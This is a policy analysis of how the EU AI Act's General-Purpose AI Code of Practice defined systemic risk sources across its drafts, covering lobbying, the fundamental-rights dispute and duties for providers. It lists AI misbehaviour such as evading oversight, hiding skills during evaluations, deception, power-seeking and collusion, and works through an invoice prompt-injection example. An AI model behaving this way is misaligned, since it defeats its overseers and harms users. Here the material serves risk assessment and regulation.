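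The German parliament's lobby register contains two unsigned papers on the Code. Microsoft's entry there, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), lists the company's German subsidiary as the sender of both. The subsidiary sent them to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025, each time after the deadline for comments to the chairs, so they may differ from what Microsoft wrote in the surveys.

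Microsoft did not mention discrimination in its February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. It asked the chairs to limit risk assessment and mitigation to what a provider can do "exclusively at the model layer", and objected to testing a model for every relevant way others might deploy it. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper similar in tone, proposed a stricter limit, under which the taxonomy would include only risks that providers can effectively mitigate in the model. The chairs had accepted in the second draft that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

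Two large providers asked for discrimination to be moved to a specific place in the Code, and the chairs moved it there in the next draft. This match is closer than any between a public comment and the removal of "dangerous", but it does not prove that the companies caused the move. The chairs gave a legal reason that they could have reached alone or on the AI Office's advice, and other confidential replies may have made the same request. The companies' papers do show that they wanted a change to the compulsory risks, each of which brought tests and tiers with it.

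### Replies to the third draft

Participants had until 30 March to comment. In a response published on 13 March, Hugging Face objected to three of the four compulsory risks. It accepted the fourth, cyber offence, because developers can describe plausible harms and measure them. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models, and complained that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It suggested moving all three risks to Appendix 1.2, at least until the first review of the Code two years later.

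It mainly argued that these three risks would shut out small and open developers. It said that nobody could prove due diligence without a scientific consensus on how to assess the risks. A large company could still produce results loosely related to a vague risk, but small and open developers depend on methods that other scientists accept. The point about vague definitions is good, but the argument from current models is weaker because evidence about early 2025 models could go out of date before the first review.

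In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the chairs to take only one risk, harmful manipulation, off the compulsory list. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model, and noted that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. It proposed listing manipulation in Appendix 1.2 or 1.3 instead, "as a risk factor". Appendix 1.3 would have been an odd place for it, since that appendix described features of systemic risks, such as how fast the harm spreads. Risk factors belonged in Appendix 1.4, which already listed manipulation as both a capability and a propensity.

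Human rights and consumer groups wanted a longer compulsory list. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, protested against the "downgrading" of fundamental rights and of protections against sexual abuse images. CAIDP, a member of three of the working groups, also objected. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, published by Tech Policy Press, called the list of optional risks "shockingly broad".

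Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying every vehicle built with it. The comparison supports making the provider responsible for faults that spread from its model to thousands of products, but it does not settle what to do about harms that depend on how people use those products. Microsoft wanted to leave more of the responsibility for faults to the companies building the products.

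The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, gave priority to who does the testing. Its entry in the German register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2024), states that the Code should require tests by qualified, independent third parties. The third draft required outside assessment, which Microsoft asked the chairs to make voluntary. But under Measure II.11.1, assessors only had to examine the risks that the provider had selected, so outside testing would not have restored discrimination as a risk that had to be assessed.

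Neither Hugging Face nor Microsoft mentioned Appendix 1.4.

### Does the Act limit the Code to risks specific to high-impact capabilities?

The chairs base their case on Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Damage to fundamental rights appears later in the definition, as one of the effects that can make such a risk significant. On this reading, a risk to fundamental rights counts only if it is specific to those capabilities. Microsoft accepted this test and wanted the chairs to apply it more strictly, arguing that manipulation failed it too.

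The fullest reply is CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), dated 18 March. CDT objected that the chairs required a direct causal link between a model's most advanced abilities and each risk, even after the model had been classified as having systemic risk. CDT thought that classification should be enough, because the Act describes its thresholds as strong predictors of systemic risk and recognises that such risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also pointed out that Recital 110 names harmful bias and threats to privacy, and that the Act requires codes to take account of international approaches.

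CDT made one factual mistake, claiming that the draft left out environmental risks altogether, when Appendix 1.2 lists them. Its legal argument also has a gap. If every serious risk from a qualifying model counted as systemic, the words "specific to" would have almost no effect, and a recital cannot remove a condition from an article. CDT's argument about reach is stronger. A bias that matters little in one product can harm many people when thousands of products inherit it, and models gain that reach partly because they are so capable. The chairs themselves listed the number of users as a source of systemic risk.

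CDT's fallback argument is the strongest because it relies on the chairs' own test. CDT cited research on prejudice against African-American English, which found that larger models processed the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds for the most advanced models, discrimination is tied to capability, and a provider would have to select it even under Measure II.3.1.

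The chairs' other reason, that different laws deal better with some risks, has no basis in the definition. A risk does not stop being systemic because a second law also addresses it. CDT showed that those laws leave gaps:

- The Act's duties on fundamental rights mostly apply to high-risk AI systems, and a product built on a powerful model may not be one.
- The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
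- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated gatekeepers and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The chairs also applied this reason unevenly. Article 5 bans manipulative systems, as Microsoft noted, but harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, took a middle position in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). It accepted that the Act limited the Code but argued that the law "left ample margin" for stronger consumer protection. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, expressed "grave concern" to Virkkunen. They feared the EU was giving way to US companies and the Trump administration, Fortune (2025) reported. Their protest is evidence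 of what some legislators had intended, but it does not change the wording they agreed to.

The Act's text supports the chairs in requiring a link to high-impact capabilities, but it does not show that discrimination lacks such a link, and the chairs did not explain why they thought it did. According to the third draft's preamble, gaps in the Code do not free providers from their duty to assess systemic risks. If discrimination is a systemic risk in law, Article 55 requires providers to assess it regardless of the appendix.

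### The dispute over access to the chairs

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the change to discrimination as part of a wider pattern. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the chairs' workshops with model providers. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. According to the investigation's sources, the organisations excluded from the provider workshops did not receive the minutes that the Commission had promised.

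Google had made the opposite complaint in January, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but the campaigners were concerned with who could talk to the chairs directly. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

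The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the third draft, which offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry, and BEUC thanked them for one on 24 March, when only six days remained for written comments. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19 said participants heard at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

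The campaigners also questioned the role of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for example, had won a Microsoft partner award while working for the Office. Sources told the campaigners that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. A chair who read only a summary might never have seen a detailed comment on the list of risk sources. But the campaigners gave no example of a distorted summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said ties to providers are not automatically a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

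On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting. Written comments had closed three months earlier, so the survey responses would not include any requests those companies made in those weeks.

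## The final Code, July 2025: "affordances and other systemic risk sources"

The chairs made few changes to the list of sources in the final Code, published on 10 July 2025, although they had more than three months after written comments on the third draft closed. In Appendix 1.3, they kept every item from the March draft, added one capability, split one propensity in two, reworded several other entries and renamed the third group "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources".

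In the drafts, the chairs explained their changes to the list in short notes. Appendix 1 of the final text, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has no such notes, so it is harder to tell why the list changed in July.

### The list as adopted

The final list has 37 items, shortened here:

| | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances and other sources |
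|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offensive cyber capabilities | Misalignment with human intent | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
| 2 | CBRN and similar weapon capabilities | Misalignment with human values | Scalability |
| 3 | Capabilities that could infringe fundamental rights | Using capabilities in harmful ways | Release and distribution strategies |
| 4 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Hallucinating, producing misinformation or obscuring sources of information | Level of human oversight |
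| 5 | Operating autonomously | Discriminatory bias | Vulnerability to removal of guardrails |
| 6 | Learning new tasks | Lack of performance reliability | Vulnerability to model theft or leaks |
| 7 | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Lawlessness | Lack of appropriate infrastructure security |
| 8 | Self-reasoning, including awareness of evaluations | "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification or "power-seeking" | Number of business users and end-users |
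| 9 | Evading human oversight | "Colluding" with other AI | Offence-defence balance |
| 10 | Self-replicating, self-improving or changing its own implementation environment | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | Vulnerability of the affected environment |
| 11 | Automating AI research and development | | Lack of appropriate explainability or transparency |
| 12 | Processing several modalities | | Interactions with other AI |
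| 13 | Using tools | | Inappropriate use of the model |
| 14 | Controlling physical systems | | |

The chairs also restored a definition of a risk source, which they had dropped in March. The new definition uses the word "might", which brings it closer to ISO 31000 than the first draft's version was, and the confusing example of model theft is gone.

The final Code also reduced the overlap between risks and sources. The March draft had made sources such as self-replication and deception a compulsory part of the description of loss of control. In the final Code, loss-of-control risks "may emerge from" them instead. A provider can now read them as causes of the risk, which is how Appendix 1.3 treats them.

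The final Code no longer includes the caveat that many capabilities are useful and do not by themselves imply a systemic risk. In March the chairs had marked it as possible material for a recital, but it appears in neither the final appendix nor the chapter's ten recitals. The closest text is a recital on innovation, which favours safety methods that preserve "beneficial capabilities", for example in biomedicine. The listed items are still only "potential" sources, so the legal effect of the omission is probably small. But providers can no longer cite an explicit statement that a capability such as forecasting does not by itself imply a systemic risk.

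### The four texts compared

| Text | Headings of the three groups | Items | Duty attached to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Dangerous model capabilities; Dangerous model propensities; Model affordances and socio-technical context | 6, 7, 12 | Signatories "consider" the sources "particularly relevant" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Model capabilities; Model propensities; Model affordances and deployment context | 7, 9, 13 | Signatories "commit to considering" the sources when they analyse risks |
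| Third draft, March 2025 | Model capabilities; Model propensities; Model affordances and contextual factors | 13, 9, 13 | Signatories "shall" write scenarios for each risk, with sources based "at least" on the list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Model capabilities; Model propensities; Model affordances and other systemic risk sources | 14, 10, 13 | Signatories "will" analyse characteristics of possible risks, "such as" their sources, based on the list |

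The duty in the last row comes from Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and the seven other chairs and vice-chairs responsible for this part of the Code.

The third group's name has become more open-ended, but the group itself has hardly widened. It had twelve items in the first draft, counting the line on feedback loops that lacked a bullet point, and has had thirteen in every text since. The chairs last exchanged items in March, when they removed three and added three. The line under the heading mentions "model properties", which sounds broader but also dates from March.

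The list of capabilities did grow, though less than the numbers suggest. It went from seven bullet points in December to fourteen numbered items in July. If each ability named in a combined entry counts separately, the total rose only from sixteen to twenty-one. The seven additional items have different origins:

- Two come from splitting entries. The chairs separated cyber capabilities from weapons, and autonomy from adaptive learning.
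- Three come from the third group, which had covered modalities, access to tools and access to physical systems.
- Evading human oversight had been an example under one of the systemic risks.
- The capability to infringe fundamental rights is the only one that the chairs added in July.

The tenth propensity also comes from a split. In July, the chairs divided March's single entry for misalignment with human intent or values into two. This resolves the ambiguity created by "and" and "or" in the earlier drafts, because a model that faithfully serves a swindler now falls under misalignment with human values but not misalignment with human intent.

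### What "other systemic risk sources" covers

Under the glossary's definition, the new half of the heading, "other systemic risk sources", covers any factor that might give rise to systemic risk and is not a capability, propensity or affordance. Because the group is already part of a list of systemic risk sources, this title gives the reader very little information.

The new name is still more accurate than the ones it replaced, which did not fit items such as explainability and criminals' motives well. The chairs had used almost the same name, "other sources of risk", in the first draft's measure on mapping sources.

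The chairs changed the heading but not the opening sentence of Appendix 1.3, which still refers to "model affordances, and contextual factors", as it did in March. Either they considered the two names interchangeable, or they changed the heading late and overlooked the sentence. Neither explanation suggests that they wanted to change what the group covers.

The name could matter in borderline cases such as model concentration, which ALLAI had proposed as a source in 2024. A provider could have argued that its competitors' market shares are not part of its own model's "deployment context", but it would find it harder to argue that they are not a "source". However, the line under the heading is narrower than the heading, since it mentions only the model's configurations, its properties and "the context in which the model is made available on the market". The chairs also called the whole list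 "non-exhaustive" in July, so a provider could not safely ignore a serious source merely because no heading fitted it.

The chairs never defined "affordance". Access to tools is clearly one, and the number of end-users is clearly not, but scalability and the level of human oversight could be either affordances or "other" sources. This uncertainty has some practical importance because the rules on testing mention affordances but not "other" sources.

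### A capability to infringe fundamental rights

The third item on the final list of capabilities covers any that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The chairs gave no example. One might be the ability to identify strangers from street photographs, which a government could use to track protesters for months. Another might be the ability to infer someone's health or sexual orientation from ordinary messages.

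The adjectives "serious" and "persistent" both limit the item. If a model reveals the medical records of a million people once, the infringement is serious but perhaps not persistent. The wording is close to Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, on serious and persistent breaches of the Union's values by a member state, though the chairs did not cite it. The word "infringement" also has a basis in the AI Act because, as CDT pointed out in March, the serious incidents that providers must report include infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

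This is the only capability on the list defined by the harm that might follow, rather than by something a model does, such as planning or using tools. Testers cannot measure it directly, so they first have to think of an ability, such as recognising faces, and then work out whether people could use it to infringe rights on a large scale. The word "dangerous" worked in much the same way in the first draft, but it also applied to planning and forecasting. The final Code limits this approach to a single entry, where it is reasonable to ask about possible harm.

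The listing of a capability to infringe fundamental rights matters mainly for legal reasons, because the March dispute over discrimination was about the link to high-impact capabilities. By including it, the chairs accepted that some harms to rights can come from what a model is able to do. A signatory can no longer dismiss all of them as products of a model's biases or of customers' choices. It can still argue that a particular ability is not high-impact because older and weaker models have it too.

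The item covers discrimination less well than it covers privacy or surveillance. When a model ranks job applicants unfairly, the cause is usually a bias rather than a capability, and the list of propensities already included discriminatory bias. The chairs also added "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of misalignment with human values, which covers such a model better than the item does. But they did not return discrimination to the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

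In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre paper, Torchio and Goodger (2025) called the new capability "a step forward" and wanted the AI Office to add discrimination in a later revision. Appendix 1.4 of the final Code still singles out four systemic risks, although the paper wrongly says that the Code no longer distinguishes between them. The chairs did give the other risks more weight than in March, when Appendix 1.2 had offered them for "potential consideration". In July, the chairs wrote that signatories "will draw upon" examples such as non-discrimination and privacy when they list possible risks.

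### Misinformation and obscured sources

In March, the entry on hallucination read only "Tendency to 'hallucinate'". In July, the chairs added tendencies "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information".

These are three different faults. A model hallucinates when it invents a court ruling. It produces misinformation without inventing anything when it repeats a false medical claim common in its training data. It obscures sources when it summarises a newspaper's investigation without naming the newspaper, or credits the wrong one. Such a summary may be entirely true, but the reader cannot easily check it.

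The chairs had removed "misinformation" from the list of risks in December, but the final Code lists it as a source of risk. This is less demanding for providers, because they have to set tiers only for risks. They consider misinformation as a possible cause of something larger, such as election manipulation.

### How an item's group affects testing

Under Appendix 3 of the final Code, which vice-chair Alexander Zacherl reproduces on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a signatory organises its tests by systemic risk, and no group of risk sources has its own assigned tester. The signatory's own staff and independent outside evaluators both test the model. The outside evaluators are not required if the signatory cannot find qualified ones or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The tests must bring out the model's "capabilities,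 propensities, affordances, and/or effects". A provider would have to study most of the "other" sources, such as the number of malicious actors, by different means. Measure 3.1 suggests literature reviews, market analyses and databases of past incidents.

The group an item belongs to therefore affects whether anyone tests it in the model, and whether outsiders take part. Several items changed groups between the second draft and the final text:

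| Item | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Third group | Capability |
| Scalability | Capability | Third group |
| Tools | Third group, as access | Capability to use them, and third group as access |
| Physical systems | Third group, as access | Capability to control them, and third group as access |
| Deception | Propensity | Capability, and an example under a propensity |
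| Security | Propensity, together with reliability | Third group, as infrastructure security |

The final Code treats the handling of images or sound as a capability, which the provider and outside evaluators can test before the model has any customers. They might check, for instance, whether the model refuses a typed question about a pathogen but answers the same question in a photograph. The classification also affects which models are exempt from outside evaluation because they are similarly safe to an existing model. To qualify, a new model must have no known differences in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A provider that adds speech to an older model has changed a capability, so it has to ask whether the change could cause such an increase. If it could, the provider cannot skip the outside evaluation.

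The opposite happened with **scalability**. Suppose a provider makes a model ten times cheaper to run, so a fraudster can run ten times as many copies for the same money. The model has no new capability, so the change does not fall under the words just quoted. It counts only if the provider foresees a materially different risk scenario or has "other reasonable grounds" to believe that the risk has increased. A careful provider would notice the change, but the chairs no longer point to it directly. Testers can reproduce some of the effect, because Appendix 3 requires adequate computing budgets and mentions parallel runs. Once a model can be downloaded, users supply the computers and the provider loses control over scale.

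The provider can test a model's ability to use tools and control physical systems without any customers. In July, the chairs broadened the description of tool use to cover hardware as well as software outside the model, so it now overlaps with controlling physical systems. Companies that build products with the model partly determine what it can access, but the provider has to anticipate what they will do. Under Appendix 3.2, its tests have to match the model's expected use, including tool access. The provider works this out from the integrations it plans or considers, and from known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own. If similar models commonly have access to company email, the provider has to test with an email account, but it does not have to guess that one customer will connect the model to the gates of a dam.

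The final Code lists deception as both a capability and a propensity, so a provider has reason to test two versions of a model. Appendix 3.4 gives evaluators access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version can show how well the model can deceive, but it is a poor guide to how often the released version deceives its users. The December draft listed deception only as a propensity, so a provider could have settled for testing only the released version.

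The company's security staff handle infrastructure security by protecting the servers that store the model. Under Appendix 4, the company should run frequent attack exercises as appropriate, but it needs independent outside reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate. Outside evaluation of the model, by contrast, is the normal case. In July, the chairs added "appropriate" before "infrastructure security", having newly defined the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A weakness is therefore tolerable if it does not affect such a risk. The move to infrastructure security also left a gap, because a model that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page is insecure even if the company's servers are safe. In December, "lack of reliability and security" covered that weakness. The closest item in the final list is vulnerability to the removal of guardrails,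 which covers only some cases.

In March, the chairs had added or restored two capabilities, evading oversight and recognising an evaluation. A model with both could hide its skills, which would make every other test less reliable. Under the final text, testers must use techniques that minimise the risk of such deception. The glossary also lists measuring or reducing a model's ability to evade oversight as one way to show that a test result is accurate. A provider would be wise to look at these two capabilities first.

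Inappropriate use is at the other extreme because it depends on people the provider may never meet. In March the chairs had called it "inadequate use", which could have meant that people used the model too little. A provider cannot test what its customers will choose to do, but it can explain the model's limits. The Code's Transparency chapter requires it to give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand those limits, normally within fourteen days of a request. The glossary's definition of "appropriate" also covers grammatical variations of the word. Read literally, it would make any use that does not serve the assessment or mitigation of systemic risk inappropriate, including asking for a recipe, though the chairs clearly did not intend this.

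### Links to the comments made since March

In its questions and answers on the final Code, the European Commission counts over 1,600 written submissions for the drafting process. At most 1,117 came from the opening consultation and the surveys on the first two drafts, so at least about 480 must concern the third draft. Only a small share of these are public.

A link between a comment and a change counts here as "documented" if someone involved in the process confirmed it, "plausible" if someone publicly asked for the change, or something close to it, before the chairs made it, and "unknown" otherwise.

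The fundamental-rights capability has the best evidence. CDT had argued that risks to rights do emerge from high-impact capabilities. In April, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) came even closer to the eventual wording. It said that the International AI Safety Report "accepts fundamental rights risks as part of GPAI's [general-purpose AI's] capabilities". This claim is not quite supported by the quoted passage, which lists established harms, such as biased outputs and privacy violations, without describing them as capabilities. The chairs already knew the report, since they had taken a definition from it for the March glossary.

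Legislators also applied pressure. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), negotiators of the AI Act wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that, after the final Code came out, the rapporteur Brando Benifei said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. This is good evidence that their pressure had some effect on the text. But Benifei did not say which provisions he meant, and he is at least as likely to have meant the stronger wording on non-discrimination and privacy in Appendix 1.1 as an item in the list of sources.

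WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* was less favourable. The organisation, which works on video and human rights, complained that private-sector interests had come before civil society's requests on fundamental rights. The two judgements can both be right, since the legislators may have won some new wording while WITNESS measured the result against everything it had asked for.

The additions on misinformation have weaker parallels. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, warned of "growing risks of misinformation through AI hallucinations" in *From bad to worse*, its response to the third draft. The chairs also linked misinformation to hallucinations in July, but CEPIC was writing about the future of the press and did not ask for a change to the list of sources. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process on 2 April over the lack of safeguards for the right to information,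 according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. Leaving gave it less influence on the wording but may have drawn the chairs' attention to the subject.

The comment closest to the chairs' phrase about obscured sources is from WITNESS (2025), which wanted users to be able to identify "the source and nature of generated content". WITNESS was mainly concerned with tracing content back to the AI model that produced it. The chairs' phrase more naturally refers to the sources of the information in an answer, so the match may be a coincidence.

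| Change between March and July | Closest public comment | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to infringe fundamental rights | CDT; 5Rights Foundation; the negotiators' letter | Plausible; Benifei's statement documents influence on rights provisions in general |
| "Disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of misalignment | The same | Plausible |
| Tendency to produce misinformation | CEPIC; Reporters Without Borders | Plausible |
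| Tendency to obscure sources of information | WITNESS | Unknown |
| "Contextual factors" becomes "other systemic risk sources" | None | Unknown |
| "Appropriate" and "inappropriate" in three items | None | Unknown |
| Loss of the statement on beneficial uses | None | Unknown |

The new heading is most likely the result of editing. In July, the chairs defined "systemic risk source", along with terms such as "systemic risk scenario" and "systemic risk tiers", and then used it in the heading. They seem to have treated "appropriate" in the same way. The providers' earlier complaint about sociotechnical factors does not explain the new heading, since a broader name does not address that complaint.

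### The chairs' closing statement

In a statement published with the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the work had "required making difficult trade-offs and dealing with challenging legal constraints". They credited feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, but did not describe any of the trade-offs, connect them to particular provisions or mention the list of sources.

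The chairs gave some indication of which legal limits they had in mind. They said the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. They had assumed throughout that only about five to fifteen providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. One remedy they proposed was for the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

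This fits the final list fairly well. If harm to fundamental rights counts only when it is tied to advanced capabilities, adding a capability recognises such harm without departing from the definition. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the Code also may not create obligations beyond those in the Act, so new material is safer in a list of potential sources than in a list of risks that every signatory must assess.

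The chairs asked the Commission to adopt the narrow reading, so they may well have agreed with it. The statement therefore does not show that they wanted to go further on fundamental rights and that the law stopped them. It also does not cover the last weeks of drafting. A group of members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, complained to the Commission about that period. According to Andrews, they objected that the Parliament had no say on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft. Their examples were public transparency and weaker rules on assessing and mitigating risk, and they did not mention Appendix 1.3.

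## What the final list requires of providers, and how it has been used since

A company that has signed the Code needs the list of sources at the start of its risk assessment, when it identifies the systemic risks its model poses. The chairs called the listed items "non-exhaustive, potential" sources for that purpose. Under the second draft, signatories would have considered the sources later, when analysing risks they had already identified.

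### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

Measure 2.1 offers two routes to a systemic risk. On the first, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the signatory takes three steps:

1. It compiles risks that its model could pose, based on five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). It takes into account what it knows about its own model, similar models and past incidents.
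2. It analyses relevant characteristics of those risks, "such as" their nature and their sources.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

The second route involves no analysis, because the signatory simply adds the four specified risks.

On a literal reading, the list of sources therefore matters only for risks outside those four. A provider has to include cyber offence, for example, even if its model is poor at hacking.

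Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" scenarios for every identified risk, including the four, but does not mention sources. In March, the chairs wanted each scenario to include sources based "at least" on the list, so the final wording is looser. The difference may be small in practice, because a scenario describes how a risk might materialise, and describing this for a cyber-attack requires considering the model's skills and tools. Measure 3.3 also requires signatories to take the information from Measure 2.1 into account when they model each risk.

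Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must describe how the signatory identified risks of the five types. No measure requires it to say which of the listed sources it considered or rejected. But the AI Office can ask for evidence of key decisions under Measure 10.1, so a careful provider would keep notes.

### An example: a model that pays invoices

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is unusually good at operating other software. The provider expects thousands of companies to let the model read and pay their invoices.

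Formally, the provider should begin with the types of risk, but it may find it easier to read through the sources first. The capabilities that stand out are using tools, operating autonomously and planning over a long horizon. The provider also marks a lack of performance reliability among the propensities, and picks access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of business users from the third group.

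The provider next compiles possible risks. The Code's examples include risks to economic security. One such risk is that criminals hide instructions in invoices, the model follows them, and many companies lose money at once. No item on the list closely matches the model's weakness of following hidden instructions. Because the list is non-exhaustive, the provider should add that weakness.

The provider must then decide whether the risk is systemic, using the three conditions in the AI Act. The effect on the market could be significant and could spread through every product built on the model. It is harder to judge whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act also requires. The provider might reason that the risk arises only with advanced models because nobody trusted weaker ones with payments. Or it might reason that weaker models obey hidden instructions too, and drop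 the risk. The measure leaves this judgement to the provider.

If it keeps the risk, it writes a scenario. A gang sends the same doctored invoice to 20,000 companies on a Friday evening, and the model pays most of them before anyone returns to work. The scenario suggests what to evaluate:

- whether the model can complete a payment from start to finish in realistic accounting software;
- how often it obeys an instruction hidden in a document;
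- whether a human approval step stops the payment, or staff approve whatever the model proposes.

The provider also estimates from its sales how many companies will use the model this way. Under Appendix 3.2, its testers must be at least as good as the gang in the scenario at drawing out the model's abilities.

Finally, the provider needs a criterion for an acceptable level of risk. Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be based on capabilities and allows providers to add propensities. Such tiers suit this example badly, because the danger comes mostly from the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions. But payment fraud is not one of the four specified risks, so the provider may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It could set a maximum share of hidden instructions that the model may follow.

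### Where the three groups recur

The chairs used the names of the groups throughout the chapter, but not always all three.

| Part of the chapter | Groups named |
|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests (Measure 1.2) | Affordances, as one example |
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) and elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | All three, and "effects" |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | All three, and "effects" |
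| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Capabilities; propensities are optional |
| Description of the model in the Model Report (Measure 7.1) | All three |
| Grounds for updating the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | All three |
| Definition of a "similar model" (glossary) | All three |
| Safe reference models (Appendix 2.1) | All three, and safety mitigations |
| Similarly safe or safer models (Appendix 2.2, point 3) | Capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations |

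None of these passages mentions the "other systemic risk sources" from the third group's new heading. Providers must still account for those sources in the safety margin in Measure 4.1, which must allow for changes in systemic risk sources of any kind.

The glossary defines model elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that testers can measure their full range. This makes sense for capabilities, which testers can bring out with better prompts or more computing time, and for affordances, which they can add by connecting tools. Enhancing a propensity is less clear, because testers who push a model until it lies mostly learn that it can lie.

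The gap in Appendix 2.2 has more practical consequences. Appendix 2.1 requires a provider to know enough about the older "safe reference model", including its affordances. But point (3) of Appendix 2.2 leaves affordances out of the differences the provider must look for, although the chairs had named them in the corresponding rule in March.

Suppose the provider in the example first released its model as a chat assistant, and later gives it access to customers' bank accounts without retraining it. The model's capabilities and propensities have arguably not changed, but the provider still has to make the comparison because the glossary treats a model with different tools as a different version. As with a gain in scalability, the change counts if the provider foresees a materially different risk scenario. A model emptying customers' bank accounts is plainly such a scenario.

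But the provider has to think of that scenario on its own. If it does not, it may skip outside evaluation, free access for outside evaluators after release, and the public summary of its Model Report. Measure 7.6 provides some protection because it gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require an updated report and a new full assessment.

### Official action since July 2025

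In August 2025, the Commission found the Code adequate under Article 56(6) of the Act but left it open to monitoring and possible adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The AI Board also confirmed that the Code was adequate. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not among them, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the list of systemic-risk sources. The list matters to few of the other signatories, since many are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk.

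The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

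The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission intends to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A signatory that ignored the list could therefore face questions about Measure 2.1.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The question about monitoring relates closely to two listed capabilities, evading human oversight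 and recognising an evaluation, but the Commission is not known to have asked about the list itself.

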